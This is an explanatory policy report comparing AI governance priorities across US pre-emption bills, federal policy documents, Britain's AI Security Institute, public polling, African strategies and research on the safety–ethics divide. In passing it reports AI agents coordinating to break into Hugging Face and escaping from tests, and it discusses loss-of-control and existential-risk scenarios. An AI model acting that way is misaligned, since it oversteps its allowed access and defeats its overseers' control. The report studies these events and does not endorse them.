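The FRONTIER Act's July text was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports connected with catastrophic risk. States could still have protected children from AI and regulated those who use it. In November Trahan went further and proposed a federal floor, under which a state law stays in force if it protects people more than the federal one. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

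A federal floor is easy to apply when two laws differ only in degree. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would plainly be stricter. It is much harder to say whether a state law requiring public reports protects people more than a federal law requiring confidential ones, and a court might take years to decide.

Anthropic's position on this appears to have moved in the opposite direction. CNA reports that in June the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there is a strong federal law. Anthropic's October draft would override some state laws, including California's. The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law, which is harder to accept because it gives the government less power than the FRONTIER Act did.

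The Trump administration has targeted different laws. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, months after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could also lose some broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

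A group of Democratic senators introduced a bill in March 2026 to repeal the order. Congress's drafts would mostly have replaced state laws on catastrophic harm. The administration has instead put the most pressure on an anti-discrimination law, for which it has offered no federal equivalent.

### Competition and growth first

The administration's reason is that the United States must build the best AI before China does. The White House warned that conflicting state laws would undermine "our ability to lead in the global AI race", according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House's legislative plan of March 2026 refers to a national strategy of "global AI dominance" and opposes a new federal body to regulate AI broadly.

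The argument against American rules that slow AI companies assumes that whoever leads in AI will also lead in weapons, cyber defence and industry, and that the lead will be hard to reverse. If American companies slow down and China's carry on, the rules would protect nobody, because the world would get the same dangerous technology slightly later, from a government that Americans cannot vote out.

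Growth adds to the case, because a richer country can pay for hospitals, retraining and defence, and people who are ill now would benefit from faster medical research. Trump has called AI a "Major Growth 'Engine'", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Complying with rules also takes a larger share of a small company's income than a large one's, so 50 different state systems could leave AI in the hands of a few large companies, which many critics of the industry also fear.

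This position treats a permanent Chinese lead as the irreversible disaster to prevent first, even though nobody can say how likely it is. Catastrophists reason about loss of control in much the same way, so a supporter of this position cannot consistently dismiss loss of control merely because it is uncertain.

The argument about 50 state systems is a good reason to have a single national standard, but that standard could be strict. The argument also applies poorly to the frontier laws, because the main duties in California and New York fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the two laws use almost the same definitions. CCIA, a trade group, estimates from its own assumptions that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI.

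Some safety rules would also help the United States compete. California's law makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a rival that stole one would gain the results of years of work at little expense. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who often hears the China argument, wants American laboratories to work with Chinese ones on shared tests and ways to verify them. If that succeeded, slowing down would put the United States at less of a disadvantage, but the plan depends on Chinese cooperation, which no American law can require.

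Trump's statements have varied. In September, WLRN reported, he wrote that strong regulation would drive the industry into "oblivion and bankruptcy" and, in another post, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

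His administration has acted more firmly than most of these remarks suggest. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what the administration already does. So even a government that puts competition first has judged some models risky enough to intervene. But it has relied largely on executive action and voluntary agreements, which a later president could drop and which set no fixed threshold that the public could hold the government to.

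## Comparing official priorities with what experts, the public and poorer countries say

The bills before Congress are only a small part of what the American government has written about AI. Since 2020, presidents, agencies and legislators have produced hundreds of orders, guidelines and proposals. Researchers have begun to count which risks these documents cover, and the counts can be compared with expert ratings, opinion polls and other governments' strategies.

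### What 684 federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws and policies. Each document's last major step, such as introduction or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 risks in MIT's Delphi study. A 1 means the document does not mention the risk, a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 means it sets out explicit measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

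The breadth of coverage is the share of all documents that score 2 or 3. Depth is the share of those documents that score 3. For example, 184 documents mention loss of privacy, a breadth of 27%, and 48 of them describe measures in detail, a depth of 26%. The most and least covered risks are below, with some others that matter to the three approaches:

| Risk | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 49% | 22% |
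| Governance failure | 39% | 40% |
| Unreliability | 38% | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 37% | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 27% | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 18% | 33% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 16% | 43% |
| False information | 13% | 27% |
| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 43% |
| AI goals that conflict with human ones | 6% | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 6% | 5% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 5% | 19% |
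| Power centralisation | 3% | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 2% | 0% |
| AI agents interacting | 1% | 11% |
| Welfare of AI systems | 0% | – |

Governance failure may be ranked too high. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an older version of the mapping, reports that the model handled this category too poorly for anyone to rely on the result.

The documents do not clearly favour catastrophists or their critics. Detailed measures against weapons and cyberattacks appear in 48 of them, against dangerous capabilities in 40 and against discrimination in 37. Officials wrote most often about whether AI systems are secure and work properly, and people in every camp want both.

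The documents differ most from expert opinion on risks to society as a whole. The Delphi panel put power centralisation among the five most severe risks, but only one of the 684 documents describes detailed measures against it. The panel was also worried about environmental harm and inequality, even after mitigation, but neither appears in more than 6% of the documents.

Hung and colleagues suggest that officials find these subjects hard because they raise questions of fairness, affect many groups and have no obvious culprit. Security and privacy, by contrast, already have laws and regulators. Interacting AI agents are a newer and more technical problem, and only nine documents mention them. Six months after the study's cut-off date, OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into Hugging Face.

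The MIT AI Risk Initiative has applied the same method to all of AGORA, which held more than 1,000 documents in March 2026. The five least covered risks were the welfare of AI systems, interacting agents, the devaluation of human effort, power centralisation and environmental harm. The first four were also the least covered in the federal study, but this agreement adds little independent support because most documents in the wider mapping also come from the US federal government.

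### Finance and health care

The Delphi panel's median vulnerability rating for finance and insurance was 5 out of 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. Only 14% of the federal documents mention the sector, and only 20% of those about fraud and scams do. By contrast, 57% of all the documents mention public administration, which the panel thought less vulnerable to most risks. One likely reason is that a president can tell federal agencies how to use AI without asking Congress for a law.

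To rank these mismatches, Hung and colleagues convert each vulnerability rating to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtract the share of documents about that risk that also mention the sector. For finance and fraud, the gap is about 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. They square a sector's 24 gaps, average the squares and take the square root, which gives extra weight to the largest gaps. Finance has the largest overall gap. In a second version, which also accounts for depth, finance and health care have the largest gaps.

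These scores can rank sectors but cannot show how much coverage is enough. Closing the gap completely would require nearly every document about fraud to mention banks, and many to also mention hospitals, schools and shops.

### Why a low count does not show neglect

Banks and hospitals had strict rules long before AI policies existed. AGORA leaves out most general laws, so it misses rules that apply to a bank whether a person or a program makes its decisions. A sector with few AI documents could therefore leave its customers unprotected, or existing law could already protect them well. Hung and colleagues think the gaps in finance and health care are still worth examining, since general rules may not fully cover problems such as opaque decisions. The same caution applies to power centralisation, because competition law already limits some of it.

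The study also counts every document equally, so a bill that died in committee has the same weight as a law, and a minor provision the same weight as a major executive order. One of the enacted documents is a section of a flood-forecasting law that mentions AI as a possible research subject for hydrology fellows.

The scoring also has weaknesses. According to CSET, the researchers chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the model tends to score a risk as covered wherever a document uses governance language. Secret national security documents are missing. Even an accurate depth score reflects how much detail a document contains, not whether its measures work.

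Counting enforceable rules avoids some of these problems. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 laws, policies and company commitments on 29 types of risk. A 0 means the text ignores the risk, and a 3 means it includes both measures and a way to enforce them. The average is 0.64, and only 2% of the scores are 3s, almost all of them for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. Economic and social risks also score low. The scores are one person's judgment, but a different method has produced a similar gap, so AGORA's rules are less likely to be the only cause.

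### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

The tasks a government gives an institution are often better evidence of its priorities, because staff then spend their time on them. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

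On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

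Kyle denied that this was a change of direction, telling Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". His claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the Bletchley summit, had also told MPs that unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

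Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition. Britain had defended the Bletchley agenda similarly, by pointing to other forums. This defence is reasonable if the other programme has comparable staff and access to companies, but a competition for new ideas cannot test an unreleased model as the institute can.

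Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's work. He said there was still a need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, argued instead for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people use AI.

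The AI Security Institute's work is broader than its name suggests. *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute also monitors AI's effects on the labour market and its use in health care and justice. So the government kept loss of control, which catastrophists care about, and fraud and child abuse, which are already documented harms. It dropped discrimination, a central concern of the fundamental-rights approach.

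Britain's budget follows a similar order. In October 2026 the government announced about £600 million for AI, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The package includes:

- £165 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats and for countermeasures against pathogens
- £130 million for cyber defence
- £120 million extra for the AI Security Institute
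- £23 million for research on AI's economic impact

None of the items CNA lists addresses discrimination. Timing partly explains this. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the announcement came two days after governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP.

### The summits in Paris and India

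The emphasis of the international summits changed after Bletchley, from "safety" there to "action" in Paris in February 2025 and "impact" in India in February 2026. In Paris, US vice president JD Vance said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025). About 60 countries signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. A few days later, Kyle called AI a technology "to supercharge, not suppress" as he renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute.

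Work on the older agenda continued under the new names. During the summit in India, Britain announced that £27 million was available for research on preventing misaligned AI. The money supports about 60 projects, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. British ministers presented the research as a way to win public trust and so speed up the adoption of AI. A government can evidently fund research on catastrophic risk while giving growth as the reason, so a summit's title is weak evidence of what its participants fund.

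### What the public puts first

Voters' stated priorities depend heavily on how pollsters ask. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). They also tested campaign messages on 1,063 Americans that October. Their results and other polls give three different pictures of voters' priorities.

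People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but most said they were worried when pollsters asked about particular dangers of AI. In the five countries, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about jobs. Other polls have found that around 60% worry about losing control of AI, so on this kind of question extinction-related fears are about as common as everyday ones.

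The American test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the one in each set most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk came last.

This test measures which messages persuade people, not which risks they want governments to put first. Someone could think extinction is the worst danger and still find a slogan about it unconvincing. A single message can also lower a theme's average score. Mental health scored badly mostly because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore", and without that line the theme's average was neutral.

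Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans feared that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, and a Eurobarometer survey in which more than 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively. They suggest that stronger labour protection makes Europeans calmer. That may be true, but one question was about losing jobs and the other was about technology in the workplace, so the same person could hold both views.

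The team says openly that it takes extinction seriously and wants campaigners to talk about jobs and children because this may build support for laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. Its finding that warnings about extinction persuade few people is therefore unlikely to be wishful thinking. Its psychological explanation is less secure. The team says people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but admits it has no direct experiments showing that these tendencies shape reactions to AI.

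Specific tragedies seem to attract attention. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news of a 16-year-old's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure of opinion, though. All these polls also came before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

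### What African governments emphasise

The five countries in that survey are all fairly rich, and most of the Delphi panel came from Europe or North America. Governments elsewhere may reasonably order the risks differently. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, looked at what African governments say about AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements dated 2023 to 2026 from ten countries and the African Union, and the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union. They rated each strategy's tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specific its plans were.

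They divide safety into two kinds. Proximate safety concerns near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. In Kenya's 2022 election, for example, altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions. Structural safety concerns longer-term dangers, including the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the weakening of democracy, and AI that pursues its own goals. This second category includes both fears of a machine takeover and complaints about large technology companies, which people in the American and European debate usually treat as rival concerns.

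All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on development. Nigeria links AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety varies much more:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

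Written strategies can overstate the priority governments give to safety. Ethiopia's strategy scores medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches score low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

The risks that governments discuss are mostly proximate. Iluobe and Selvan say that structural risks are largely absent. This seems slightly too strong, because they report that Kenya's strategy names "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms as problems, and both fit their definition of a structural risk. They do not report checking whether two readers would rate a document the same way, and they left out some statements because of language difficulties. The study also covers governments that have already addressed AI, while most African states have no national strategy, so the continent as a whole probably pays even less attention to safety.

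One explanation is poverty. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu said Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept that a government with too few hospitals may reasonably leave uncertain risks until later, but reply that disinformation and job losses are already happening there, and that decisions about infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse. They call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". That claim is more plausible for election rules than for hiring specialists in frontier models, because a specialist's salary could pay for a nurse instead.

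A government should also consider what it can change. Zambia has as much to lose from a global catastrophe as California, but its regulators can act against fraud and fake election audio more easily than they can inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, where they have no authority. Even an official who fears extinction can therefore defend putting near-term harms first at home. Structural risks call for diplomacy, in which African governments have little influence. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and safety tests designed elsewhere do not work reliably in African conditions, partly because of the continent's many languages. A joint African position would require fairly little from each country and could address both the lack of influence and the unreliable tests.

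### How much public concern should decide

The public has a right to make part of this choice. Studies cannot determine how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one death, and the people who bear the risks and pay the taxes have a better claim than researchers to decide. A ranking made without the public would not be neutral either. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public pays little attention to an issue, and on AI these include well-funded companies.

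Public concern is a much worse guide to how likely a harm is. People judge an event more probable when they can easily recall an example, so one widely reported death can affect their judgment more than a thousand unnoticed refusals. A ministry guided by polls would also have to choose among them, because jobs and loss of control worry similar numbers of people in one poll format but rank at opposite ends in another.

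A more modest view is that officials should rank risks on the evidence and voters should only set limits, for example on how much to spend or how many private messages the police may search. This protects unpopular but necessary work, such as preparing for a pandemic that few voters are thinking about. But limits alone give voters no say in what the work is for, and a government could stay within them for years while ignoring something most people care about.

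It seems better to ask the public about values and researchers about facts. A pollster could describe programmes that cost the same, state what each would probably achieve and how uncertain that is, and ask people to choose. The answers would be more useful than a list of worries, though they would still depend somewhat on the wording. Governments also could not use them to decide whether to protect people's rights. Few Dutch voters had a second passport and claimed childcare allowance, and the treatment of those families would have been unlawful even if most voters had not cared about them.

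## Agreeing on measures when people disagree about priorities

Voters and experts will still disagree when a government has to pass its next law. The government can still act by backing measures that several camps want for different reasons, treating present harms as possible causes of later catastrophes, or assigning different risks to different institutions. All three approaches are harder to use when a measure that protects some people takes something away from others.

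### Agreeing on the measure but not the reason

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. Stix and Maas think this suits urgent problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies adopted.

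They also argue that experts influence governments more when they are united. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to one concrete goal and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and, they argue, missed a chance to shape policy. A few selected cases cannot show that unity caused these outcomes, but a minister can easily ignore two groups of experts who contradict each other.

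Four measures that come up throughout the debate make a good test of the idea:

| Measure | What catastrophists gain | What supporters of the near-term approach gain | What supporters of the rights approach gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Records of near misses, such as agents escaping from a test | Early notice of new kinds of harm | Evidence that a system treats a group unlawfully |
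| Outside audits | A check on dangerous abilities before release | Proof that a company's fix works | Proof of bias that a rejected applicant could not get alone |
| Whistleblower protection | News of models that nobody outside the company has seen | Warnings from staff who see a product hurting people | Warnings from officials who see their agency breaking the law |
| Liability | Companies bear more of the risk they create | Compensation for victims | A remedy in court |

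People can support the same measures without changing how they rank the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI will take over, also want incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Even the Trump administration, which puts competition first, has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors.

Whistleblower protection probably comes closest to full agreement, because it costs little and leaves companies free to build what they like. Few employees would risk $2 million in shares to speak freely, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. But a law that covered only people who report catastrophic dangers would not protect a tax official who noticed that the agency's software was singling out dual nationals, so supporters still need to agree on whom the law covers.

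Incident reporting has a similar problem, since a duty to report only deaths and injuries misses wrongful refusals of benefits and break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. A broader definition would cover these, but a regulator with few staff would then have to decide which reports to read first. Audits also need different people for different risks, because someone who can test whether a model helps to make a pathogen may not know how to test whether it ranks job applicants fairly.

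Liability divides its supporters most, because they want different laws under the same name. A bereaved parent needs a court to accept weaker proof that a chatbot contributed to a death. A rejected applicant may want to sue over discrimination even if they lost no money. Someone most worried about catastrophe would want companies to buy insurance in advance, since a bankrupt company cannot pay for a disaster. One statute could contain all three rules, but a government could pass only the easiest one and say it had dealt with liability.

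Stix and Maas anticipate much of this. They warn that such agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out when the partners would stop cooperating, and that an early deal on one policy may end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better one. Their worst case is an agreement on a vague principle such as "responsible AI development", which ends the argument without producing a policy. They recommend agreeing on something as specific as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They also admit that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which was easier to dispute in 2021 than it is after the break-ins of 2026.

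### Present harms as a cause of catastrophe

Another response to the dispute is to argue that the camps' concerns are connected. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems weaken society over the years, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

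Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had already made a related argument. An existential risk factor is something that may not destroy humanity's future itself but makes such a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. A war between great powers is the usual example. They suggest that AI systems already in use in 2022 could play this part, and one of their chains runs as follows:

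1. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and set it to hold their attention.
2. Posts that make people angry do this well, so the software promotes them, and false claims spread along with them.
3. People become more polarised and trust political institutions less.
4. A pandemic begins, far deadlier than Covid-19. Fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines.
5. The disease spreads further than it would have done in a society with more trust, and the chance of an unrecoverable disaster rises.

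The early steps have the best support, since vaccine conspiracy theories did spread on social media during Covid-19. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how much distrust the software causes or how many people would die as a result, and they call comparisons between their chains speculative. The last step is the weakest, because civilisation could recover from a pandemic much worse than Covid-19.

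Kasirzadeh's own illustration is more complex and is set in 2040, after manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and rights violations have weakened every major country. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts cannot coordinate a response, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent, since most of those economies recovered. Kasirzadeh's weaker version of the argument, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that may not be existential, is much easier to defend.

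In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, when people also resist, organise and change the rules. For example, the Grok scandal led to a European ban on sexual deepfakes within about six months, and the Dutch benefits scandal brought down a government. Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries, but says little about what would cause them. Resistance does not always make a society safer, though, and Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict.

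The idea of a slow catastrophe goes back at least to a 2002 essay in which Bostrom discussed the slow erosion of human values and noted that choices made soon might determine whether it happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites that passage and describes people losing influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses the idea to include falling shared prosperity and impaired learning among AI safety concerns. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to the repeated daily use of chatbots, and presents its scenario as an illustration, not evidence.

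This breadth makes it hard to set priorities, because if every harm might contribute to a collapse, the theory gives a minister no reason to choose one over another. It also serves supporters of fundamental rights poorly. A wrongful arrest is wrong whether or not it weakens civilisation, and a defence of the victim based on extinction risk loses force if the causal link turns out to be weak. The theory is most useful for finding present harms that could also contribute to a collapse, such as disinformation that could hamper the response to an emergency.

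### Dividing the work

Kasirzadeh thinks the two routes need different institutions. For a sudden disaster caused by superintelligence, she recommends central oversight, with international monitoring of advanced AI and a plan for emergencies. This is similar to how governments treat nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

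Such a division does not require the people in each institution to agree. Leibo and Vezhnevets (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, recommend governance with several centres of authority because they expect disagreement about ethics to last. They discuss how AI systems should handle conflicting values, but their reasoning also applies to regulators. A data protection authority can investigate a benefits office while a safety institute tests a frontier model, without either having to persuade the other.

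When a government divides the work among institutions, each may assume that another is dealing with a problem. Britain's appeals to work being done elsewhere carried the same danger. The government should therefore publish who is responsible for each risk, how many staff they have and what powers they hold.

A single institution can do something similar by dividing its staff among several risks, as an investor holds a portfolio when unsure which company will succeed. Suppose a regulator has 60 inspectors and assigns 20 to frontier models, 20 to products that are already hurting people and 20 to discrimination by employers and public bodies. If loss of control proves impossible, the regulator will have wasted a third of its staff's effort instead of all of it. It also learns something about each risk and can move people when the evidence changes. But equal shares are only a starting point,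 because 20 inspectors might be enough to inspect every benefits office in a small country and still be too few to examine one frontier laboratory properly.

### How little the two research communities engage

Governments that want joint advice will have trouble finding people to give it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) studied 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, split almost equally between AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers came from two conferences, and the safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously the paper engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas, with 3 and 4 counted as high.

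By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged", with low scores on both scales. The other 163 divided as follows:

| Type | Papers | What the papers do |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 72 | Combine ideas from both fields without discussing their disagreements |
| Bridging | 59 | Discuss the disagreements and look for common ground |
| Confrontation | 32 | Reject the other field's position |

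Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% versus 0.34%). Safety papers were more likely to bridge the two fields, but only 2.14% did.

The 95.4% figure does not necessarily show hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take part in the dispute, but their scores cannot distinguish papers that refuse from papers to which the dispute is irrelevant. A paper on how to stop a robot from exploring dangerous areas has little reason to discuss hiring discrimination. Many disengaged papers also cite the other field in passing. About a quarter of all the ethics papers and 40% of all the safety papers refer to the other field at least once.

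The classification is also less certain than its decimal places make it look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the higher figures are not an independent test of the model. Only 100 of the papers they checked were a random sample of the disengaged ones. If the model had misplaced just 2% of all the disengaged papers, that would be about 67 papers, more than the total it classed as bridging.

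The problems shared by AI safety and ethics may be more useful to a government than the percentages. Researchers in both fields study why AI systems are hard to understand, whether tests measure what they are meant to, where training data comes from, how people misuse models and why governance fails. They also find that one safeguard can undermine another, as when toxicity filters disadvantage marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint research on such conflicts, what tests can prove, open models, groups of interacting AI systems and public oversight. Audits ought to be an easy point of agreement, yet only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics discussed oversight, compared with 13 of the 38 from safety.

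*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, December 2025) examines who writes papers together. Among 6,442 papers selected from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the two fields depends on a few people, because the most connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But that share was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, not from a split between the fields.

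Both studies found that close contact is uncommon, but neither shows that researchers in the two fields have nothing to discuss. Someone can write about the other field without a co-author from it, and co-authors from different fields can write a paper that ignores the dispute. More hopefully, Roytburg and Miller's data also show that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. A ministry looking for advisers who understand both could start with these authors.

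### Where somebody has to lose

More contact would not resolve every conflict. The clearest case is the publication of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it cannot be undone. If a government allows it, someone could remove a model's safeguards and use it to harm others, for example through cyberattacks or fake sexual images of women, so the near-term camp is divided too. If the government forbids it, small companies, independent researchers and users in poorer countries lose access or have to accept a large company's terms. Among the papers that engaged with the other field, openness was the only theme whose frequency differed clearly between the three types. A company can release a model in stages, first to selected researchers and then more widely, but this only postpones the decision about the final step.

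Surveillance meant to prevent one catastrophe could contribute to another. Suppose a government orders AI companies to scan all conversations for plans to make a weapon. If people hold a billion conversations a day and the software wrongly flags one in 100,000, it reports 10,000 innocent conversations every day. Those users lose their privacy, and dissidents and groups that the police already distrust will probably suffer most. Without the scans, people could be hurt in attacks that the scans would have prevented. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that AI surveillance could help a repressive regime become permanent, and Stix and Maas list limits on surveillance among the policies the two camps could agree on. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, guards against some of the same attacks and exposes far fewer people to surveillance.

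A government could also allow only a few licensed firms to develop the most capable models. Inspectors would have fewer laboratories to watch, and the firms would have less reason to race. But rival companies would be shut out, customers would probably pay more, and countries without a licensed firm would depend on those that had one. Voters could also lose if the firms became too important for any government to punish. Without licences, however, everyone bears the risk of an accident at a company that nobody inspects. Licensing poses a problem for Kasirzadeh's proposal, because central control against a sudden disaster could strengthen the concentration of wealth and power that helps cause the collapse in her 2040 scenario. A regulator could reduce the conflict by licensing any company that meets the safety standard, but if only the richest companies can afford to meet it, wealth and power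 will be nearly as concentrated.

Fixed budgets create the most ordinary conflict. An agency that fills its new posts with specialists in frontier models will take longer to handle discrimination complaints, while one that hires investigators may fail to examine a dangerous model. Unlike the other conflicts, this one shrinks if the legislature provides more money. Until it does, the agency should say publicly which group is waiting so that its members can object.

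### Whether bridging hides a conflict of values

Some critics distrust the search for common ground. They fear it makes a dispute about power and justice look like a technical problem, and that the side with more money will define the "shared" problem. A company could, for instance, add a paragraph about fairness to a safety report without changing its product.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take this seriously, although Kasirzadeh has long argued for connecting the two fields. They warn against "false consensus" and say that open confrontation can reveal whose evidence counts and who gets to define safety. They limit their proposal to shared research problems and do not try to reconcile the communities or their philosophies. Their results also show how easily agreement can look deeper than it is. They used a language model to record the positions that the 163 papers took on risks and remedies,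 and only 1.36% were recorded as contested. Yet researchers who agree that competition undermines safety still disagree about whether companies and states can make credible promises to cooperate, which a government needs to know.

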